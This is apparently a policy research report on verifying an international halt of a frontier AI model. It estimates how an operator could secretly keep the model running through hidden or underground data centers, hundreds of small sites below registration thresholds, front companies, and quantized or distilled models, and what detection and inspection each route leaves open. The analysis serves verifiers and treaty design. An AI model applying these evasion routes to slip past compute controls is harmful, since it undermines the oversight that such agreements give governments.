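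A worldwide bound is too loose for checking a single operator. To notice that 10,000 of 110,000 chips are missing, the verifier has to know the operator's purchases to within about 9%. Public estimates are unlikely to be that accurate, but manufacturers' delivery records might be. An agreement should therefore require manufacturers to hand over records from before the halt, including records of individual chips if they have them. Such audits could quickly cover much of the world's AI computing power, since five American companies own about two-thirds of it, as Epoch AI reports. The operator might claim that it had scrapped the missing chips, so the agreement should also require proof of destruction.

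### What a site shows at different sizes

The building can be small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 2,000 square meters of floor space, less than a third of a soccer field. Heat is harder to hide, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

| H100-equivalents | Power for servers | Copies of the model (illustrative) | What is visible outside | What it resembles |
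|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6,250 | Large halls, extensive cooling, usually a substation and rows of generators | Other very large data centers, some heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 625 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Equipment normally found on much bigger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 62 | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | 6 | A 12-meter container with ordinary condensers | Almost any commercial building |

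Koopmanschap and Barten support this sequence with building statistics. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers instead of towers. These are long boxes, and chillers of this kind serve 19% of US commercial floor space. With 100 H100-equivalents, the cooling units are similar to the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

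Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But at 10 MW, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. US officials have identified 137 mining sites, with an average capacity of 75 MW. At 100 kW, the load is typical of millions of businesses that run refrigerators or telecom equipment around the clock.

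Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If the operator tries to hide its site, they say, a verifier can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open analysis, as its source acknowledges. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier for recognizing data centers. In its test, it recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The operator might therefore be able to hide anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 chips.

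Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a search of a whole country, that error rate matters as much as the rate of misses. If a program screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. At 0.1% they would still have 1,000, which is a lot of visits, especially if the host government has to approve each one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than a single open project, but no public figures show by how much.

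### How Epoch finds data centers and what it misses

Epoch's data center map is the best public demonstration of what a determined outsider can find. Epoch's researchers usually start with a lead such as a company announcement, news story or social media post, then look for the site in satellite images. For instance, a New York Times story alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when a search for a Meta data center turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

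Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the owner and the planned buildings.

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch at first wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. According to Epoch's analysis, its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

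Much of this method would fail against a secret site. The owner wouldn't announce it and, if the owner were a state, probably wouldn't file a public permit. Epoch acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing power. Our operator's hidden site would draw 10 MW. Some of Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide anything. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but it shows that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can't always be identified from outside.

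A verifier could skip the written leads and search satellite images directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer and puts the resolution needed to see a data center's main features at 50 centimeters or better. One pass over a country of a million square kilometers, for example, would cost at least about $15 million, which is little for a government. Finding the data centers in those images would be harder. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack a recognizable shape.

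A verifier can also use old images. An operator that built its site two years before the halt can't remove images of it from commercial archives, and these may show when the land was still bare and when the chillers arrived.

Infrared images can help show whether a suspected site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. A data center may do so because its chips run constantly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's 3.5-meter-resolution thermal images show when a data center starts operating. SatVu sells these images, so its claim needs independent testing. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-meter building fills about 160 pixels, which should be enough to measure its warmth. But the images don't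 show what is producing the heat, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other kinds.

### Underground, military and self-powered sites

Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment needs more research. Their conclusion about sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents means that nobody has shown a verifier would find one, which isn't evidence that such a site could stay secret for long. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions several ways to hide a data center, including building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water and placing it inside a power plant. Each method removes some traces of the data center but creates others.

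Rock hides the building, but digging produces rubble. A hall of 2,000 square meters with a 6-meter ceiling means removing 12,000 cubic meters of rock, or 1,200 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each, before counting the access tunnels. An old mine or bunker avoids most of that work. The heat still has to go somewhere. Removing 10 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 240 liters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in three hours. An underground site therefore needs a river, a lake, the sea or cooling equipment at the surface. (These figures are illustrative.)

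Governments already use geophysical methods, such as measuring vibrations in the ground, to look for underground construction. But the sensors have to be close to the site, and the operator can dampen the vibrations from its pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these methods as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

A military base has guards, staff with security clearances and often its own power supply. The state can keep aircraft and drones away, although satellites still pass overhead. But rival intelligence services probably watch the base already and have years of images for comparison, so new chillers might attract more attention there than on an industrial estate. The bigger difficulty for foreign inspectors is that governments have many reasons to keep them off a base, so a refusal is weak evidence of a hidden data center. Negotiators might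 get further by asking for the right to measure a base's electricity supply and heat from outside the buildings. A company could hide a data center on a base only with its government's help.

A hidden data center that generates its own power doesn't need the electricity utility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and say that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make it look normal. But the fuel has to be delivered. As an illustration, diesel generators supplying 10 MW at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour would burn 60,000 liters a day, or about two tanker trucks' worth. Gas can arrive by pipeline instead, but then the gas company has records much like those the electricity utility would have kept. Turbines are also visible from above. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how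 Epoch tracked gas turbines that xAI had installed in Mississippi to power a data center across the state line in Tennessee.

Putting the data center inside a power plant would help hide both its electricity use and its waste heat. A steam plant that generates 500 MW typically discards more than 500 MW as heat, so another 10 MW from the data center would be hard to notice. The plant would sell about 2% less electricity, and managers might attribute the difference to the plant's own pumps and fans. To check that explanation, inspectors would need access to the meters at the generators and at the grid connection. Plant workers would also see the servers arrive.

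The seabed is a less likely location, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The paper examines a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents and finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 chips, and technicians can't reach into a sealed capsule to make even simple repairs, such as reseating a cable.

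That objection is weaker for a false halt, because a failed server stops only one copy of the model. Microsoft left a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kW, so our operator would need about 42 of them.

Underwater sites also leave most of their traces before they open. Teague and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and they use this as a proxy for which countries can make large pressure vessels. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, and they carry tracking transponders. Once a site is running, satellites are unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water.

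Suppliers can provide evidence of all these sites, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents to find hidden data centers. They also propose checking the designs of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. A hidden room would be most useful to the operator during a partial halt, when the rest of the building still draws power.

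The operator also needs builders, technicians and guards, any of whom might reveal the data center. Wasil and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. Rewards of that size might work well against a company whose employees are free to leave, but they would be less effective against a state that can restrict its staff's travel and threaten their families.

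### A tenth of the service at the detection limit

If the operator puts a tenth of its declared capacity in one hidden site, it is right at Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites detect cooling equipment rather than chips, so the limit is really on the site's power use, and how many chips that allows depends on the hardware.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 2.1 kW each. At that rate, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's newer site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 0.8 kW each by Epoch's figures, so 10 MW would support about 12,000. An operator with recent Nvidia chips could therefore hide about two and a half times as much computing power behind the same cooling equipment as one with Huawei chips. As chips become more efficient, a detection limit of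 10 MW will allow a larger hidden service.

A verifier has a good chance of spotting a 10 MW data center with satellites, and confirming it with infrared images, power records or an inspection, if the operator takes no special care to hide it. If the operator puts it in an existing tunnel, a military base or a power plant, the verifier probably needs a tip from an insider or a gap in the sales records to know where to look.

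A remnant of 1,000 chips is much easier to hide. At 1 MW, it looks like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and by Epoch's rule of thumb it would cost about $38 million to build. Satellite searches are therefore of little use against an operator that can manage with 1% of its service, and the verifier has to rely on delivery records and people. Even an operator that wants 10% could split it among ten 1 MW buildings.

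## Splitting the service among many small server sites

Ten 1 MW buildings are hard to find, but each holds 1,000 undeclared chips, so an inspector who gets inside one has probably caught the operator. The operator could instead divide its chips among sites too small for the agreement to require reporting. An inspector who finds one of those sites still has to show that it belongs with the others.

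### Registration thresholds

A registration threshold is the cluster size above which an agreement requires owners to report their chips and accept monitoring. Agreements need one because nobody can inspect every computer in the world. Many proposals also limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give numerical thresholds. The lowest cluster threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty proposes registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.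 The other three proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Governments have also used training thresholds, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists three.

| Proposal or law | Training compute (FLOP) | Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed to keep 10,000 H100-equivalents unregistered (illustrative) |
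|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Registration above 16 | 625 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁵ | No figure | Not applicable |
| *A Narrow Path* | License above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | License above about 100, ban above about 10,000 | 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | License above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | License above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 | 10 |
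| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Reporting above 10²⁶ | Reporting above about 100,000 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Safety evaluation above 10²⁵ | No figure | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ | No figure | Not applicable |

The conversions use the MIRI draft's figure for an H100, 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, our operator could have kept all 100,000 of its declared chips in one place and still fallen just short of the US order's cluster threshold.

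The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together over any network. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each state would have to register the location, type, number and available serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the threshold. Smaller sets could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as their owners didn't combine them, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The draft also bars states from breaking up a large cluster to avoid registering it.

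Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed it by accident. Sixteen H100s would also take about a week to reach the amount of training at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the amount at which the ban begins. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. They expect even 16 to be challenging, though they leave room to reduce it to 8.

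### What the MIRI draft requires of inference

The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models. Scher and colleagues cite running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. At registered sites, inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a large new model. If these methods couldn't establish that, the owner would have to switch the chips off. If they could, our operator could openly keep running its trillion-parameter model.

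Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They acknowledge that a more dangerous model would also require controls on inference, which would be more invasive, and that it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 covered some inference, so negotiators may face that problem fairly soon.

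An agreement to halt a particular model could combine MIRI's registration rule with a ban on running that model. But MIRI chose the 16-chip threshold largely to make secret training slow, so it might not limit secret inference.

### The gap MIRI found for training

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, published on 9 April 2026, describes a gap in the draft. Someone could secretly gather thousands of chips into small groups, or nodes, each below the threshold. If inspectors found one, the owner could deny doing anything prohibited. Training a banned model across the nodes was already illegal, because the definition of a cluster covered scattered chips that work together.

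Slow connections between nodes once seemed to make this impractical. A newer method called DiLoCo lets each node train its own copy of the model for many steps before the nodes average their results, and compression reduces the amount of data they exchange. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far such methods could scale. It extrapolates the efficiency losses measured in published experiments to larger models and many more nodes. The user sets the chip type, number of nodes, connection speed and length of the run. The main scenarios assume nodes no faster than 16 H100s, 100-megabit internet connections and about two years of training.

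MIRI published the full report by Rahman on 28 May. In the simulator, two nodes with $1.6 million of hardware could break the draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 nodes and $31 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 nodes and $3.8 billion.

Some of the cheapest configurations avoid registration because the draft counted only speed. Nvidia's older A100 chip has the same 80 GB of memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed. Fifty A100s therefore stay below the 16-H100 threshold while holding 4,000 GB, which lets each node train a much larger model. MIRI responded by adding a limit on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, would now also need registration.

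According to MIRI's April post, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces an evader to use five times as many nodes. The full report gives the same factor of five but an extra cost of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The later figure is better to use because it refers to a specific case. The post also assumes that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, but the largest network in the report's main results has 4,706.

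All of these figures depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency factors used at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the simulator extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run based on DiLoCo, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Rahman considers the finding that training on small nodes can cross existing thresholds robust, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP.

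### Why neither limit stops inference

MIRI's analysis doesn't address secret inference, which is much easier to divide. Splitting 10,000 H100-equivalents into groups of 16 gives 625 sites, each drawing about 16 kW before cooling and running one copy of our operator's model. Sixteen H100s are exactly at both limits, and the agreement requires registration only above them. The model's weights take up 1,000 GB of the 1,280 GB of memory at each site, leaving 280 GB of working memory, or 2.8 GB for each of 100 conversations. These figures and the others for our operator below are illustrative.

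The memory limit restricts training much more than inference. Rahman estimates that a node with 1,280 GB can train a model of only about 91 billion parameters. That is 14 bytes per parameter, because training stores proposed changes and running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. Inference at 8 bits needs one byte per parameter plus working memory, so the same node can run a model about eleven times as large.

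Using many small sites also wastes far less computing power in inference than in training. One of Rahman's training scenarios uses 625 nodes too, each with 50 A100s. Together they match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but splitting the work among so many nodes wastes about 85% of their computing power. Much of that loss comes from averaging the results of many separately trained copies, which is unnecessary when the copies only answer questions.

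Inference also needs little network bandwidth. If each of the 100 conversations at a site receives one 1,000-word answer a minute, the site sends about 80 kilobits per second. Rahman's training nodes use up to 40 megabits per second, or up to 500 times as much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between the machines in a two-machine cluster. Training with conventional methods sent about 1 GB per second, while inference averaged about 10 KB per second. They propose capping traffic between machines at around 1 MB per second, which would let a data center keep serving users but make large-scale training impractically slow.

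That cap could help verify a ban on training, but it would be useless against our operator, whose sites would each use about a hundredth of the permitted traffic.

The memory limit does hinder inference somewhat. An operator with A100s could otherwise fit three copies of the model into one unregistered site of 50 chips, but under the limit each copy needs its own site. A model with more than 1.28 trillion parameters wouldn't fit in such a site at all, even at one byte per parameter.

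If negotiators halved both limits, to 8 H100-equivalents and 640 GB, our operator's model would no longer fit at a single site below the limits. The operator would have to shrink the model or spread each copy over two sites, which would slow the answers and create steady traffic between the sites. For inference, the best memory limit is therefore just below what the halted model needs. But many more universities and small companies would then have to register their servers.

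### Setting up and repairing 625 sites

The chips cost the same wherever the operator puts them. Suppose each site rents for $3,000 a month, electricity costs 15 cents per kWh at small-business rates, and 25 technicians cost $150,000 a year each. Rent then comes to $22.5 million a year, electricity to about $13 million before cooling, and technicians to nearly $4 million. The total of about $40 million is several times the $7 million electricity bill for the same chips at a large site, but much less than the $175 million to $263 million a year for renting equivalent chips abroad. A government or a large company could probably afford it.

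Time is a bigger problem. If two people need three days to equip a site, ten teams working in parallel need about 188 working days, or nine months, to finish all 625. The operator would therefore have to start well before the halt. The most convenient time might be the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registration, when many owners would be moving chips for legitimate reasons. But the draft lets inspectors accompany transfers and demand records of who held the chips in transit. A verifier would do well to ask for those records from the day negotiations become public.

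The sites also need repairs. Rahman uses the interruptions in Meta's training run to calculate a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. If each failure took a site offline for three days, about 14 sites would be down at any time, a little over 2% of the service. Users would hardly notice, but technicians would have to make up to five visits a day to supposedly unrelated premises, though remote restarts would probably fix some of the failures.

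Sixteen kilowatts is also a lot of heat for an ordinary room, about as much as eleven portable heaters running day and night. Server fans are loud, too. A landlord, an electrician, a fire inspector or a burglar might come across the equipment. If each site had a 1% chance of discovery per year, outsiders would find about six a year.

The 1% remnant is far easier to manage. Its 1,000 chips would fill 62 sites, with one failure every two days, and would need only two or three technicians. Splitting it up mainly helps the operator by making each site look lawful if someone finds it. It adds little physical concealment, because a single 1 MW building is already difficult to find.

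### What one discovered site proves

Many organizations, including universities, hospitals and start-ups, own servers with 16 AI chips for legitimate purposes. No good count exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Each of our operator's sites would draw about a sixth of 0.1 MW, so there are probably far more sites of that size. An inspector who finds one of the operator's sites can't tell from its size that anything is wrong.

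Rahman rates six measures against secret training on small nodes. The table below lists these ratings, and in the last column we consider how each measure would work against our operator's 625 inference sites.

| Measure | Rating against private groups | Rating against states | Use against dispersed inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Almost none, since 80 kilobits per second is enough |
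| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Weaker still, since the copies exchange no data |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Good for registered chips, though inference needs fewer chips than dispersed training |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Similar, since people still install and repair every site |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Small if the model fits |
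| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Depends on whether one site leads to others |

A registry is the most promising of these, because 10,000 missing chips would leave the same gap in sales records whether they were at one address or 625. Some proposed chip features would also help. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from known servers, and a group of chips that stopped answering would be a warning sign. Another design, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless the authorities renewed its license. Both would work on chips running inference. A related feature that limits fast communication between groups of chips would not stop inference, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate quickly with each other. Rahman points out that these features don't exist on current hardware and that many existing chips can't get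 them later, so chips an operator already owns could lack them for years.

Challenge inspections, which inspectors carry out at short notice, work best when evidence from one site leads to the next. The United States and Russia conducted 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, visiting 625 sites would take almost 35 years. Rahman expects that even a single training node could yield evidence about the rest of its network. An inference site may reveal less because it never contacts the other copies, but the system that distributes questions to all 625 sites must have a record of them. Inspectors who find one site should therefore try to trace its questions back to that system. They should also ask who bought the site's servers, who pays its rent and who repairs it, because the same names may turn up at other sites.

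The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman suggests a similar program for unauthorized training. To be useful in a halt, it would also have to reward people who report unauthorized inference.

Negotiators could remove much of the legal cover for small sites with two rules. The agreement should forbid running the halted model on hardware of any size, so that even a single copy below the registration threshold is a violation. It should also apply the threshold to each owner's worldwide total of chips, so that failing to declare a small site or a lease abroad would itself be a violation. This second rule would still exempt most hobbyists, but an operator could evade it by using 625 front companies that each claim to own 16 chips.

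### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The closest real test of dispersal is probably China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to compete at solving numerical puzzles, and the winner of each round earns new coins. The miners' combined computing power is called the hashrate.

China's share of world Bitcoin mining was already falling before the government's crackdown in June 2021. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts it at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The reported share was effectively zero in July and August, but *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) puts it at 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022. Because world mining was growing, the January share represented more computing power, about 40 exahashes (billion billion guesses at the puzzle) per second compared with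 30 in September.

The fall to zero was probably exaggerated. The Cambridge researchers get their location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine computing power and share the rewards. Miners can disguise their location by connecting through a server elsewhere. The data show 3.1% of world mining in Germany, where the researchers know of no meaningful mining. They doubt that so much Chinese capacity could have returned within a month, since hidden sites take time to find or build. More likely, many miners never stopped but hid behind foreign servers during the crackdown, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident. A verifier who trusted the summer figures would have reported complete compliance.

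Yet a lot of mining did stop for a while. The world hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June, then recovered to 194 in December, almost its level before the ban. Much of that recovery came from miners who had moved abroad. Those who stayed in China relied largely on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

The ban remains in force, but mining continues. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports an estimate by the tracking service Hashrate Index that China had 14% of the world's hashrate in late October 2025, or 145 exahashes per second. That rate is more than three times the January 2022 figure, though faster machines account for some of the growth. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes through the cryptocurrency trade press.

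This history is discouraging for a verifier, since the Chinese authorities were policing their own territory and could enter buildings and examine electricity records in ways no foreign inspector could. But the figures count only the mining that continued. They don't show how many miners the authorities caught, how they caught them or how hard local officials tried, so nobody can use them to calculate the chance that a hidden site survives.

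Bitcoin mining also differs from AI in several ways. Mining machines were plentiful, and many were already in private hands when the ban came, whereas AI chips come from a few manufacturers whose sales records a verifier might obtain. Miners were mostly separate businesses, so catching one did not necessarily lead to others, but our operator's 625 sites would share an owner and a repair crew. Miners also had no users who might reveal them. Mining needs very little bandwidth, so it is a poor guide to dispersed training but a fair guide to dispersed inference.

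A hidden AI service would also be harder to notice than hidden Bitcoin mining. Anyone could see from Bitcoin's total hashrate that the lost computing power had come back, even without knowing where the machines were. There is no public count of the questions that AI models answer, so 625 hidden copies could start work without changing any figure that a verifier can look up.

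## Replacing the model with a smaller one

The operator can also shrink its model so that each copy needs far fewer than 16 chips. A model that fits on one chip is much easier to hide but less capable. How much that matters depends on how the operator shrinks the model and what its users want from it.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

The size of a model's weights follows from a simple formula:

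memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values, so each weight takes fewer bits to store. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16. If the weights in a group lie between −1 and 1, the largest rounding error is about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.067 at 4 bits. Software limits this error by scaling small groups of weights separately, which adds several percent to the file size.

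| Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Hardware for one copy (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 8 H100s |
| 70 billion | 8 | 70 GB | 2 H100s |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 1 H100 |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A laptop |

Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 usually has almost no effect on performance, and rounding them to 4 bits usually lowers scores on ordinary tests by up to a few percentage points. Small models usually lose more than large ones, and below 4 bits the answers tend to get worse quickly. Developers can reduce the loss by training a model to tolerate rounding, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20B, which it released with most of its weights at about 4 bits. In Epoch AI's tables, that model answers 62% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Three Qwen3 models with 14 to 33 billion parameters,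 released a few months earlier, score 60% to 67%. The comparison shows that a 4-bit model can be competitive for its size, though it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

A verifier should therefore assume that the operator can halve its model's memory without making its answers much worse. This weakens the case for lowering the MIRI draft's registration limits to 8 H100s and 640 GB. At 4 bits, our operator's model fits on one eight-chip server with 140 GB to spare. A memory limit that excluded it would have to be below 500 GB, or about six H100s, and an operator willing to accept worse answers could shrink the model further.

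Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the model's answers. Removing scattered weights saves less memory than it seems to, because the software has to record the positions of the ones that remain. Removing whole layers saves memory directly but damages the model more, so developers usually train the pruned model again to recover some of its ability.

### Learning from a larger model

Quantization alone can't make a trillion-parameter model fit on a single chip, since even at 1 bit per weight it would take up 125 GB. To get a model that small, the operator needs distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. An operator that sells AI services may therefore already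 have a suitable student.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the teacher's:

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training averages this loss over all positions in the text. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

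If the student learns from text alone, its training data contains only the token w* that the teacher wrote, and the loss becomes −log q(w*). This gives the student much less information than the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "The fever is most likely caused by" and gives influenza 60%, Covid 25%, malaria 5% and everything else 10%. An overconfident student gives 80%, 10%, 2% and 8%. Counting "everything else" as one token, the student's loss on the full probabilities is 1.16, which would fall to 1.03 if it copied the teacher exactly. If the training text contains only "influenza", the student's loss is 0.22, lower than the 0.51 that a perfect copy of the teacher would have. Malaria would appear on average only once in 20 such completions.

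An operator that owns the teacher model can train a student on the teacher's full output probabilities, while an outsider who buys answers usually gets only text. An in-house student should therefore learn more from the same number of examples.

Storing the teacher's full probabilities for one trillion tokens would take 200,000 TB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, so a developer would normally keep probabilities for only the few dozen most likely tokens at each position or run the teacher alongside the student. The text alone takes up about 4 TB, and the teacher can write it before the halt. A verifier who confirms that the teacher is off therefore hasn't ruled out training a student on its answers.

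### What a student saves in hardware

A 70-billion-parameter student at 4 bits leaves 45 GB of an H100's memory free. If each chip again handled 100 conversations, a remnant of 1,000 chips could handle 100,000 at once, compared with about 6,200 for the original model. But each conversation would have only 0.45 GB of working memory, which suits short exchanges better than long documents. If each conversation instead had 2.8 GB, as on the operator's 16-chip sites, a chip could handle 16 conversations and the remnant 16,000.

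The operator's entire service of 625,000 conversations would need between 6,250 chips and about 39,000. At the lower end it would draw some 6 MW, below Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10 MW. No other route offers such a large service from such a small site. (These figures are illustrative.)

### How much ability survives

Epoch AI compares models that can run on one high-end gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing less than $2,500, with the best models of any size. The card has 32 GB of memory, so it can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters only after quantization. Epoch's comparison uses four measures:

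- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects
- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests
- LMArena, which rates models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Intelligence Index | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
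| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not published | 85 | 87 | 69 | 1,461 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not published | 75 | 84 | 52 | 1,398 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 31 billion | 71 | 81 | 53 | 1,382 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61 | 74 | 42 | No score |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62 | 74 | 41 | No score |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 | 70 | 26 | No score |

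The best small model in this table does about as well as OpenAI's o1, which came out eight months earlier. Based on models released up to August 2025, Epoch estimates that models that can run on a single gaming card match the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months after those come out.

Small models seem to come closest to large ones in ordinary conversation. LMArena ratings work like chess ratings, so the 79-point gap between GPT-5 and the Qwen3 model means people should prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. Many users might not notice the switch in a short exchange.

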